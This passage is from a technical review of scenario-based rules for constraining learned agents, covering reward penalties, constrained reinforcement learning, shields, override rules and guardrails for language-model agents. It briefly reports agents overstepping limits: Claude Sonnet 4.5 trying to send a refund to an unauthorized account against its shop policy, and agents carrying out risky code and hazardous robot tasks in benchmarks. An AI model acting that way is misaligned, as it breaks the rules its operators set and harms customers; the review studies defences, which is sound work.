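Computing exact values means visiting every state, which soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Yaacov and colleagues therefore trained a neural network by trial and error on larger versions of the crossing, keeping only the b-threads for R6, R7 and R8. The smallest version had about 3,000 states and took a median of 2.8 seconds. The largest had an estimated 11.6 billion states and took 9.0 seconds, and no version had a median above 35 seconds. Adding trains increases the range of the program's variables but not the number of variables the network receives, so the network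 hardly has to grow.

The network is faster than the exact methods, but it learns to produce only one run that meets the requirements, not every such run. The theorem also doesn't cover the network. Always following that one run is another form of over-specification. If training doesn't produce a valid run, the requirements may conflict, or the network may need more training.

### Tracing a conflict to its rules

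None of these methods produces a list of the rules that clash. Deadlocks are the easiest to trace, because each b-thread has declared what it requests and blocks. In the water program, a tool could immediately identify add_hot and control as the b-threads in conflict. But the mistake happened earlier, when the program used up its spare cold pours. By the time the program stopped, add_cold had already finished.

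If a set of charts is unrealizable, an engineer can remove one chart at a time and repeat the check. This is practical for the elevator, where each check takes seconds or minutes. The method works well for pure prohibitions, because removing one can't make the other rules harder to satisfy.

Removing scenarios one by one to find a conflict works less well for scenarios that request events. One way to fix the water program's deadlock is to change add_cold so that it keeps requesting cold water as long as hot pours remain. But the program still deadlocks without add_cold, so someone using this method would conclude that add_cold isn't part of the problem.

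## Can an agent be trained to follow scenarios?

A behavioral program can block an event because its selection step picks every event. A learned agent picks its own actions, so scenarios need another way to influence it. During training, researchers can lower the agent's reward when it does something a scenario blocks, count violations of each scenario as a separate cost, or put the agent inside the program so that it chooses only among allowed events. Scenarios can also constrain an agent after training, as *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (Ashrov and Katz, 2023) proposed.

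### A penalty in the reward

Yerushalmi and colleagues gave each of an agent's actions an event name and ran the scenarios alongside the agent in training. Each training step has four parts:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The environment responds and produces its ordinary reward, R̃.
3. The training program checks whether a scenario blocks the action's event. If one does, the program lowers the reward.
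4. The scenarios advance as they would after any other event, run any events of their own, and wait for the agent's next action.

In a behavioral program "must not" is absolute, but here the blocked action still happens and only incurs a penalty. An agent may learn that the action is worth the penalty.

The reward that the agent receives is

R = αR̃ − Δ if a scenario blocks the action, and R = R̃ otherwise,

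where α is between −1 and 1 and Δ is at least 0. In their experiment, Yerushalmi and colleagues set α to 0 and give Δ as −4.5. Since the formula subtracts Δ, a negative value would pay the agent 4.5 for every violation. They evidently meant a reward of −4.5, so Δ should be 4.5.

Setting α to 0 removes the ordinary reward for that step. An action that would have earned 2 and one that would have lost 1 both score −4.5, so the agent doesn't learn from a violation whether the action was otherwise useful. With α at 1, they would score −2.5 and −5.5.

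The agent was Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. At each step it raises its sending rate, lowers it or keeps it steady, based on measurements such as delays and lost data. Aurora's developers had asked whether it could share a connection fairly with other senders. Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote one scenario to stop Aurora from raising its rate three times in a row.

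During training, an agent without this scenario raised its rate three or more times in a row on 9–11% of steps, or 35 to 45 times in an episode of 400 steps. An agent with the scenario did so on 0.34% of steps, or one or two times per episode. Both ended up with similar rewards, but the agent with the scenario needed about 40,000 epochs (rounds of training) to learn a good policy, while the other needed about 3,000.

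With penalties below 2, the agent failed to follow the rule, and with penalties of 10 or more, it had trouble learning its main task. The researchers found the penalty of 4.5 by experiment, and they had only one rule to tune.

The experiment measured whether the agent obeyed the rule but did not measure fairness. An agent that repeatedly raises its rate twice and then holds it steady for one step never breaks the rule, although it raises its rate on two thirds of all steps. According to the paper's text, the scenario blocks a third increase in a row, but the counter in the printed code reaches its limit one step late, so the code allows three increases in a row and blocks the fourth.

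### A price for each rule

A fixed penalty becomes harder to choose with every rule, because each new scenario may upset the balance among the others. Corsi and colleagues therefore kept the robot's reward unchanged and gave each scenario its own cost. They used three scenarios for their wheeled robot, a Turtlebot:

- Avoid back-and-forth rotation: after a turn in one direction, block turns in the other until the robot moves forward.
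- Avoid turns larger than 180°: block a long series of turns in the same direction. Each turn rotates the robot by 30°.
- Avoid turning when clear: block both turns if the target is straight ahead and the way to it is open.

The third rule depends on the robot's sensor readings, which the Turtlebot's events include along with its actions. Aurora's scenario had access only to the agent's actions. The third rule is written as a prohibition but works as a "must", because the robot has only three actions and forbidding two of them forces it to move forward. This technique would be much less useful for an agent with hundreds of actions.

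The cost cₖ is 1 on each step where scenario k blocks the agent's action and 0 otherwise. The sum of these costs over an episode is the number of violations, and J_Cₖ(π) is its expected value under policy π. Training should find the policy that maximizes the expected reward J_R(π) while keeping every J_Cₖ(π) at or below a threshold dₖ.

The standard way to handle such limits is to turn each one into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λₖ. The problem becomes

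max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − Σₖ λₖ(J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ).

(The paper prints "min" and "max" the other way around, which would train the robot to earn as little reward as possible.) Training adjusts the policy and each rule's penalty weight together. The weight rises when the agent breaks the rule more often than the threshold allows, and falls when the agent breaks it less often. Suppose the threshold is one violation per episode, and each update changes the weight by 0.01 times the difference between the robot's violations per episode and the threshold. If the robot commits 13 violations in an episode, the weight rises by 0.12. If it later commits one violation every two episodes, the weight falls by 0.005 per update.

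In their experiments, this plain version was unstable and tended to optimize only the costs, so the robots explored little and performed poorly. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a project on characters in video games, also warns that the regular method can become unstable with several constraints. Corsi and colleagues responded by giving the reward a weight of its own, α (unrelated to the α in the penalty formula), and limiting the prices:

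λₖ = λ̃ₖ / (2 Σⱼ λ̃ⱼ)  and  α = 1 − Σₖ λₖ,

where λ̃ₖ is the price before the adjustment. If the three unadjusted prices are 6, 1 and 3, their sum is 10, and dividing each by 20 gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.15. Together the rules have a weight of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the reward.

Whenever at least one multiplier is positive, this formula makes the rules' weights add up to exactly 0.5. Multipliers of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03 would give the same weights as 6, 1 and 3, so the rules would count as much for a robot that hardly ever broke them as for one that often did. However, the text describes 0.5 as an upper limit, and the program used in the experiments probably treated it as one. With a single rule, the printed formula gives the rule and the reward equal weight, which amounts to a fixed penalty of 1. Fixed penalties of that size did badly in the paper's comparison.

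Under either reading, all the rules share a total weight of at most 0.5. With 50 equally weighted rules, each would have a weight of at most 0.01, and a single violation would count for at most a fiftieth as much as a collision. Corsi and colleagues tested one to three scenarios and left larger numbers to future work.

### What the Turtlebots learned

The success rate of robots trained with three rules settled at about 95%, compared with about 87% for robots trained on the reward alone. These figures are averages over more than 100 training runs per method, which is why the 87% is lower than the 95% that the best reward-only robots reached. Reward-only robots broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, and training with the rules removed almost all of these violations.

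Surprisingly, the restricted robots were more successful than ordinary ones. Corsi and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge steered training toward better policies. This is plausible, since a robot that wastes fewer turns has more chances to learn to reach targets. But they also made other changes to stabilize training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the rules.

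*Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, compares the method with fixed penalties in more detail. With a penalty of 0.1 per violation, robots reached their targets but kept breaking the rules. With a penalty of 1, they broke the rules less often but did worse at the task. Separate costs did as well on each measure as the better of the two penalties. A penalty of 1 had been too small for Aurora, so a value that works for one agent is a poor guide to what will work for another.

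The later version also discusses a problem with rules that depend on the past. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). The back-and-forth rule breaks this assumption because the same right turn from the same observation incurs no penalty after a move forward but counts as a violation after a left turn. Without a record of its last turn, the network can't distinguish these situations.

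A network can still learn to follow such a rule without memory. For example, a robot that only turns left never turns back and forth, though it will sometimes make many left turns where one right turn would do. A more direct solution is to give the network the current state of each scenario as an extra input. For the back-and-forth rule, this input could show only which turns the scenario is blocking. Corsi and colleagues left this problem for future work.

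They list other weaknesses too. If a rule changes during training, the method has no way to adapt. And if the agent rarely breaks a rule during training, it gets little feedback to learn that rule from. That could be a serious problem for safety, since the worst accidents are often rare.

### How two Turtlebot rules leave one move

Conflicting rules are another weakness that Corsi and colleagues mention, without giving an example. Their own first two rules can conflict. The appendix to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) contains the code for all three scenarios, and the one that limits turns works like this:

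```
count = 0
repeat forever:
    wait for any move, and meanwhile block what is on the list
    if the robot moved forward or began turning in a new direction:
        count = 0, and clear the list
    otherwise, if count is 6:
        add this turn to the list
    otherwise:
        add 1 to count
```

The first left turn sets the count to 0, and the next six raise it to 6. The eighth adds the left turn to the list, so the scenario blocks the ninth. As with Aurora, this is one step later than described, since the scenario should block any left turn after the seventh. The rule has 180° in its name, but seven turns make 210°, and the eight that the code allows make 240°.

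The table shows what happens when the robot keeps turning left without moving forward.

| Left turns so far | Back-and-forth rule blocks | Turn-limit rule blocks | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing | forward, left, right |
| 1 to 7 | right | nothing | forward, left |
| 8 | right | left | forward |

After eight left turns, the robot can only move forward, even if there is a wall in front of it. Neither rule mentions walls, and each alone leaves at least one turn available. The robot also has no action for standing still, so it cannot avoid the wall by stopping.

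Suppose the robot starts in a spot with obstacles on every side except for a gap 60° to its right. Two right turns would point it at the gap. If it turns left instead, it needs ten turns to face the gap, and the rules allow only eight. As in the water program, a bad early choice can use up moves that are needed later. The robot can avoid this by planning ahead, but planning doesn't help if the surroundings can change. If something blocks the robot at nine decisions in a row, for instance because people keep stepping in front of it, no sequence of moves obeys both rules and avoids a collision. In such an environment, the two rules and "never collide" are not realizable together.

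This conflict doesn't stop the robot in training, because forbidden turns are only penalized. With separate costs, the weights of all the rules add up to at most 0.5, while the reward has a weight of at least 0.5. The penalty for a forbidden turn is therefore never larger than the penalty for a collision, which has a reward of −1. The robot in the example has good reason to make two forbidden turns and drive through the gap.

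A fixed penalty could also teach a robot to crash rather than make forbidden turns. The later version of the study also tried a penalty of 1.5. Ignoring the small rewards for progress, a robot that made two forbidden turns and then reached the target would score −1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = −2, while one that drove straight into the wall would score −1.

The code for the back-and-forth rule also has a quirk that appears only in training. When the robot turns left, the scenario adds the right turn to its list of blocked events, and it clears the list only when the robot moves forward. If the robot breaks the rule by turning right, the scenario adds the left turn as well. Every turn then counts as a violation until the robot moves forward. This couldn't happen in an ordinary behavioral program, because the selection step would never pick the blocked right turn. If Corsi and colleagues counted violations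 with this code, the ordinary robots' 13 violations per episode probably include many turns that followed a single initial violation.

### Checking the trained networks

Corsi and colleagues used Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, because a low number of violations in simulation doesn't prove that a network will always follow a rule. Marabou takes a condition on the network's inputs and a description of an unwanted output, then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces that output. If it finds one, the network can break the rule. If it proves that none exists, the network obeys the rule on every input that meets the condition.

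All 120 networks that were checked had success rates of at least 85%. Half were trained on the reward alone and half with all three scenarios. Each check had a limit of 36 hours and 6 GB of memory.

| Rule | Training | Can break the rule | Proved to obey it | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-and-forth rotation | reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Back-and-forth rotation | with scenarios | 22 | 38 | 0 |
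| Turns larger than 180° | reward only | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Turns larger than 180° | with scenarios | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Turning when clear | reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning when clear | with scenarios | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Training with scenarios clearly made a difference, since none of the ordinary networks passed any check. But 22 of the 60 networks trained to avoid turning back and forth could still do it. The inputs that cause this may be rare or may never occur in a real room, which would explain why these robots hardly ever broke the rule in simulation.

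The results are also reported separately for each rule, so anywhere from 0 to 34 of the networks may have passed all three checks. An agent that passes every check isn't necessarily safe. A robot that obeyed the first two rules on every input would have to move forward after eight left turns, whatever was in front of it.

In the later version, Corsi and colleagues write that a policy with zero cost is "almost impossible" to produce. They treat the cost as a budget and aim to keep the probability of unwanted behavior below a threshold. That is reasonable for wasted turns, but it changes what a scenario means. Someone who writes a rule such as "never enter the room while someone is sleeping" may not have an acceptable number of violations in mind.

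Verification could fill this gap by rejecting networks that can break a rule, since many of the Turtlebot networks passed. However, 45 of the 360 checks ended without an answer, even though the robot's network has only 64 hidden units. The language models that run many current agents have billions of weights, so this kind of proof is far from feasible for them.

The later version reports the same three rules and verification results, so it adds comparisons and caveats to the 2022 evidence but doesn't test a larger set of scenarios. The two 2022 studies used four rules between them, all written as prohibitions, and no agent had to follow more than three. Yerushalmi and colleagues planned to add rewards for desirable actions and to distinguish slightly undesirable actions from extremely undesirable ones.

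### Learning inside the scenarios

A program can remove blocked actions from an agent's choices instead of penalizing the agent for choosing them. The agent then takes over the selection step and learns which of the allowed events to pick.

This idea is older than the other two. Eitan and Harel added rewards to live sequence charts in 2011, according to *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In 2019, Elyasaf and colleagues used learning to guide a scenario-based player in a simulated soccer game, and the player got better at grabbing the ball.

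The pancake program, in which a network learned when to add dry and wet portions so that the blueberries could go in, uses an algorithm called Maskable PPO. At each step, the network gives every event a score z, and the algorithm converts the scores of the allowed events into probabilities:

P(e) = exp(zₑ) / Σ exp(z_f), where the sum covers all allowed events f.

Blocked events have a probability of 0. Suppose the scores are 0 for a dry portion, 1 for a wet one and 3 for the blueberries. If all three are allowed, their probabilities are about 4%, 11% and 84%. While the batter is too thick, the blueberries are blocked, and the probabilities of the dry and wet portions become 27% and 73%. The agent can't add the blueberries too early, however high the network scores them, even at the start of training, when the scores are close to random.

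The scenarios can also express a "must" by attaching a reward to a request, as the blueberry b-thread does. Yaacov and colleagues' rewards for leaving must-finish states serve the same purpose. Such a reward encourages the network to fulfill the request but doesn't guarantee it, so prohibitions remain stronger than obligations.

The network's inputs are the variables inside the b-threads, such as the number of portions so far and the thickness of the batter. These variables supply the memory that the Turtlebot's network lacked. As with the railway crossing, a larger problem doesn't add variables, so training took about as long for 500 portions of each ingredient as for 200.

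The task is easier than it looks, though. The berries can go in once three quarters of the mixture is in the bowl and more wet portions than dry ones have been added. If the program picked allowed events at random, wet portions would be ahead at that point about half the time, and the program would then usually add the berries before the dry portions caught up, so roughly half of its runs would be correct. The experiment therefore shows that learning can work inside a set of scenarios, but it is weak evidence that learning can solve a hard scheduling problem.

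The researchers report similar results for the game in which Cinderella empties buckets that her stepmother fills. Here the program doesn't control every event, because the stepmother makes her own moves. In the experiment she followed one fixed strategy, keeping equal levels in two buckets that Cinderella couldn't empty together. A network that learns to beat this strategy may still lose to another.

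If the first two rules were enforced as masks, the Turtlebot could never turn back and forth or exceed its eight turns, but it would have to drive into any wall it faced after the eighth. The penalty for collisions could teach it to avoid using up its turns, provided that the turn count was one of its inputs. It would have to learn this from crashes in a simulator, and the lesson would not help if somebody stepped in front of the robot when the masks blocked the turn it needed. The other two training methods let the robot break a rule in such an emergency, but they also let it do so at other times.

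## Can scenarios be enforced on an agent while it acts?

An engineer can also place scenarios between a trained network and its environment without changing the network. If a scenario blocks the action the network outputs, the program carries out a different one. A scenario that does this is an override rule. It needs no training run, so an engineer can add it to a network that somebody else trained and remove it later.

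### The network as one more scenario

Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, defines an override rule as a triple:

⟨P, Q, α⟩

P is a condition on the network's input, Q is a condition on its output, and α is the action to carry out when both hold. For the Turtlebot, P could be "there is an obstacle just ahead", Q could be "the network's output is to move forward", and α could be "turn left".

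A bare triple has no memory, so it can't express the rule against turning back and forth, which depends on the robot's last turn. Katz therefore writes override rules as scenarios (b-threads), which can store that information, and treats the network as a scenario too. The network requests its possible outputs, and the selection step picks the highest-scoring one that no other scenario blocks.

Suppose the robot has just turned right, and its network scores a left turn 0.6, a move forward 0.3 and another right turn 0.1. Without rules, the robot would turn left. The back-and-forth rule blocks that turn, so the robot moves forward. If an obstacle rule also blocks moving forward, the robot turns right again.

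This fallback works only as well as the network ranks its lower choices. A network can perform well if its top choice is usually right, even if its third choice is close to random. Rules can also conflict, and Katz gives an example of two sensible rules that together block every output.

Katz wrote override rules for DeepRM, a network that assigns computing jobs to machines, and Custard, which controls how fast a computer sends data, but did not measure how the rules affected performance. A longer version, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (2021), adds another case study and covers recurrent networks, which carry some memory from one input to the next. In 2023, Ashrov and Katz added two more case studies to show that the approach is feasible. The work led them to propose an extension to scenario-based modeling that makes neural networks easier to include.

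### How two careful rules run out of moves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot water tank whose controller learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inflow valve. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 1 and 2 liters flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

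Suppose an engineer writes these requirements as b-threads that look one second ahead. The overflow rule blocks "open" if the next second could bring the level to 100 liters. The wear rule blocks any change of setting until three seconds after the last change. The valve has been closed for a while, the level is 96 liters, and nobody is using water.

| Second | Level | Wear rule blocks | Overflow rule blocks | Allowed |
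|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | nothing | nothing | open, close |
| 2 | 98 | close | open | nothing |

The agent opens the valve in the first second, which is allowed because the level can't rise above 98. In the next second, the rules block both settings. A behavioral program would stop here, but a real valve is always either open or closed, so one of the rules will be broken.

The mistake was opening the valve at 96 liters. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 liters, so the valve must not open above 93, but the one-second check allows it to open at any level up to 97. An engineer could write the number 93 into the overflow rule, but the rule would then depend on the wear rule. If someone later raised the minimum from three seconds to five, the correct limit would fall to 89, and nothing in the overflow rule would show that 93 was now too high.

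### Computing a shield in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues compute such limits automatically. A shield is a program that permits only actions from which the agent can keep all the rules from then on, whatever its environment does. Computing one takes four steps:

1. Translate the rules and a rough model of the environment into state machines and combine them. For the water tank, this gives 602 states.
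2. Remove every state in which a rule has been broken.
3. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state. Repeat this until there is nothing more to remove. The states that remain form the winning region, W.
4. In each state of W, allow an action only if every state it could lead to is also in W.

For the tank, this takes less than a second. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 liters. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 liters can drain.

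A shield can't deadlock, because step 3 has removed every state without a safe action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result, that shields that never block every action are realizable in environments whose probabilities are uncertain. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

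A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it decides, as the masks in the pancake program do. It can also check the action the agent proposes and replace it if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both kinds of shield from the same "maximally permissive" strategy, which allows every action after which safety is still achievable.

The researchers tried shields on several learning agents. A simulated car that learned to drive around a block without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never hit one. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and was not allowed to surface while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented every violation and left the agent's performance about the same.

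In a grid world with a moving opponent, agents proposed either one action or a ranked list of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. Only agents that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route.

The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the real tank fills at 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters can cause an overflow even though the shield allows it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method but consider it unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the environment.

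*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model, so users don't have to write or even inspect it. In one of its test environments, the agent can slip into lava, and the shield limits the risk of each action to 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents kept away from the lava, but a small number of violations remained. The tool saves a lot of work, but users who never inspect the model won't know what assumptions the shield relies on.

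Shields also make rules harder to read. The number 93 comes from the tank's size, the fastest inflow and the three-second minimum, and none of the original requirements contains it. People can still edit each requirement separately, but after every edit they have to recompute the shield from the whole set.

### Several shields at once

Computing a separate shield for each rule would avoid this, and the agent could then choose from the actions that all the shields allow. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines shields this way but computes one for each part of the environment instead of for each rule.

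With one shield per rule, the water tank fails again. A shield for the wear rule alone allows opening the valve at 96 liters, because the valve can stay open. A shield for the water level alone also allows it, because the valve can close a second later. But if the valve opens, then in the next second the wear shield allows only "open" and the water-level shield allows only "close". Each shield looks far enough ahead for its own rule but does not account for the other rule.

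Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, found a condition that rules this out. Let Pref(φ) be the set of finite beginnings that some continuation turns into a run satisfying φ. Two objectives are mutually safety-closed if

Pref(φ₁) ∩ Pref(φ₂) ⊆ Pref(φ₁ ∩ φ₂).

In words, if each objective can still be satisfied separately, it must also be possible to satisfy both together. Under this condition, the agent always has an action that every shield allows. The tank's rules don't meet this condition. If the tank fills by 2 liters a second and nobody uses any water, then once the valve has opened at 96 liters, either rule can be kept but not both. Checking the condition means examining the rules together, which separate shields were meant to avoid.

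Avni and colleagues list behavioral programming among the approaches that, like theirs, aim to design each part independently. In their framework, every objective has its own planner, and a scheduler decides which planner chooses the next step. They found that prohibitions need more communication than goals, because a planner that is unaware of a prohibition can violate it in a single step. The planners therefore have to exchange their lists of safe actions at each step.

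Planners can meet their goals without that exchange, depending on the scheduler. In one example, a robot has to serve coffee at one end of an office and visit the other end. If its two planners alternate, the robot can move back and forth in the middle forever. If the scheduler picks a planner at random at each step, the robot reaches both ends with probability 1. For goals that the robot must reach again and again, Avni and colleagues proved that random scheduling works if every planner has finite memory and the robot can get from any place to any other.

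Prohibitions are even harder to enforce when several agents act at the same time. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The agents could be two robots at a narrow doorway, where 0 means "wait" and 1 means "go". Only the combination in which both go is unsafe, so a central shield can allow the other three. But if each robot has its own shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both have to wait forever.

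Their solution is a contract made up of one promise from each agent. If the second robot's shield guarantees that the second robot will always wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot go. Because each promise may rely on the others, an algorithm checks them all together. The agents then learn which of the approved contracts earns the most reward. An earlier method, in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), puts the agents in order and lets each rely only on the promises of those before it. People have to come up with the promises, which the paper calls "an art".

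Shields that tolerate some risk don't combine reliably either. Suppose the total risk must stay below 1%, and two shields each permit a different maneuver with a risk of 0.8%. Each shield is safe on its own, but together they let the agent perform both maneuvers and exceed the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports that a combination of safe shields may be unsafe, so engineers have to check it again. If they build a shield by adding one permission at a time, the result also depends on the order.

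### When the events are tool calls

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or sending an email. Each call has a name and arguments, so rules can treat it as an event. But the agent's environment is much harder to model than a water tank, because it may include customers, databases and websites.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language whose rules have three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer the agent is about to make. The check is whether the recipient is someone other than a family member. If so, the enforcement is to ask the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

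The researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs programs. Its benchmark, RedCode-Exec, contains 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and the agent tried to run a program for 422 of them. The results for each category add up to 333 flagged programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, probably because it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 17% of them run because they were harmless.

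The second agent controls a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent drives a simulated car, and with rules from an earlier project it obeyed the traffic laws in every run of eight scenarios.

These are strong results, but for the first two agents the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The experiments therefore show that the rules can catch dangers somebody has already described. One rule lets the household robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, such as houseplants. This protects laptops, but it also stops the robot from watering a plant that nobody listed.

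AgentSpec has no built-in way to express order. A check can examine everything the agent has done so far, but somebody has to program that check. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, make order part of the language, with words such as "before" and "after". Their system, Agent-C, can enforce a shop's policy of identifying customers before discussing their orders. In outline, the rule is:

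```
before looking up an order:
    a search for the customer must have succeeded,
    and that customer must own the order
```

A b-thread could enforce the first condition by blocking the lookup until the search succeeds. Enforcing the second condition also requires access to the shop's database, which Agent-C can query.

Agent-C checks each call while the language model is still writing it. A constraint solver determines whether adding the call to the agent's history would break the rules. If it would, Agent-C has the model write a different call, until one complies or Agent-C reaches its retry limit. Some companies don't give outsiders enough access to their models to correct a call partway through, so for those models Agent-C rejects the whole call and requests another.

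The researchers used τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. One shop policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer asked. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The table shows the overall results for two leading models of the time.

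| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Utility, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models followed the rules in 38% of cases on their own, 74% with a second language model as a judge, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The extra restrictions increased utility. Some of the increase may come from better rule-following, because utility here counts only tasks that the agent completes while following the policy. An agent that breaks a rule gets no credit, even if it then does everything the customer wanted. The restrictions probably also helped the agent complete more tasks. When Agent-C rejects an order lookup, for example, the model can identify the customer first and then finish the task.

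### Obligations and conflicts between rules

The three approaches differ in what kinds of rules they support and in how they deal with conflicts.

| Approach | Rules about sequences | "Must" rules | Conflicts between rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields (Alshiekh and colleagues) | yes | with a deadline | found in advance, as no safe strategy exists |
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | through hand-written checks | can carry out a fixed action | no check in the definition of the language |
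| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | yes | as safety properties | checks each call against the rules |

A shield can enforce a "must" with a deadline by blocking every other action when time runs short. The submarine's shield does this to make it surface before its oxygen runs out. AgentSpec rules can apply when an agent declares its task finished, so a rule could send a required confirmation at that point. None of the three can guarantee that a required action without a deadline will eventually happen.

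When several AgentSpec rules apply at once, the system carries out all their enforcements. The definition sets no order among the rules, so if one rule performs a fixed action and another stops the agent, the result may depend on which comes first.

Agent-C's rules can conflict too, even if every call gets a correct answer. Suppose a shop's warehouse wants agents not to cancel an order until they have placed the replacement, so that the customer is sure to get one. The finance department wants them not to place the replacement until they have canceled the original, so that nobody pays twice. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but an agent that follows both can't exchange any item.

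This deadlock is less dangerous than the one at the water tank, because a chat agent can apologize and pass the customer to a human. It is also easier to miss, because nothing breaks or overflows and the rate of rule-following is still 100%.

### What a block costs

Some of the Turtlebot networks could still turn back and forth after training with scenarios. An override rule applied to the same networks' actions would block every such turn. The main advantage of enforcement over training is that a block holds for every event the rules can detect and control, however unusual the situation and however the network reached its decision. But the block doesn't help the agent do its task, and may make the task impossible.

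How much performance suffers probably depends on how often the rules override the agent's choice. A Turtlebot trained on the reward alone would often be forced to use its second or third choice, in situations it rarely met in training. An agent that has already learned to follow the rules would need few corrections, so it makes sense to combine training on the rules with enforcing them while the agent acts.

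Training with a shield doesn't necessarily teach an agent to follow the rules. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign a reward to an unsafe proposal that the shield replaces with a safe action. If the proposal gets the same reward as the safe action, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. If the proposal gets a penalty, the agent can learn to avoid it but isn't guaranteed to. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

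### Which policies a program can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, studied how many of the policies people want language-model agents to follow could be enforced by symbolic guardrails. A symbolic guardrail is a fixed check in ordinary code, rather than a second language model that judges whether an action looks safe. Some guardrails restrict the order of tool calls. Others check the arguments of a call, limit which tools an agent may use, or track where confidential information goes.

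The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% had no concrete policy, only general goals or an appeal to common sense. In the remaining benchmarks, symbolic guardrails could enforce 74% of the policy requirements, mostly with simple checks that require few resources. They then built six types of guardrail for three benchmarks, which cover customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. The guardrails improved safety and security without making the agents less successful at their tasks.

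The 74% figure is encouraging for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline tickets. Under one airline policy in the study, the agent can't help if the customer has already flown any part of the trip, and a program can check that in a database. But the figure covers only requirements that somebody had already stated precisely, and most of the benchmarks had none. One of those benchmarks requires agents to maintain the "highest level of discretion and security". Somebody has to decide which tool calls are indiscreet before a program can enforce that.

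## Can people who do not program write and maintain scenarios?

The people who know what counts as indiscreet in a shop or a hospital are usually managers, clerks and nurses, and few of them program. If programmers have to translate their wishes into scenarios, some wishes will get lost on the way, and the people who had them can't easily check the result. It would be better if they could work with the scenarios themselves, which takes four separate abilities:

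- Writing: turning a wish into a scenario.
- Reading: looking at a scenario and explaining what it requires.
- Predicting: working out what several scenarios will do together.
- Changing: returning to a set of scenarios months later and altering it without breaking something else.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Many people who couldn't have written the air conditioner's one-minute rule could still read it. Somebody who reads all three b-threads of the water program correctly may still not notice that half of its runs get stuck. Most research on scenarios concerns writing and reading, and nearly all the participants were students or programmers.

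### Writing by demonstration

Play-in was the first technique to help people who don't know the notation write scenarios. Harel and Marelly intended it for domain experts and potential users as well as engineers (*Capturing and Executing Behavioral Requirements*, 2001). Their main example is a pocket calculator. To specify addition, the user presses 9, + and 7 on a mock-up of the calculator, then right-clicks the display and sets it to 16. The tool puts the three key presses in the prechart and the display change in the main chart.

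This chart covers only one sum. To cover the others, the user switches to a symbolic mode, in which the tool records that pressing X₁, + and X₂ must display X₁ + X₂. The demonstration alone isn't enough to establish this rule, because a calculator that always adds 7 to the first number would also display 16. The user has to understand the difference between an example and a rule, and tell the tool which parts of the example may vary.

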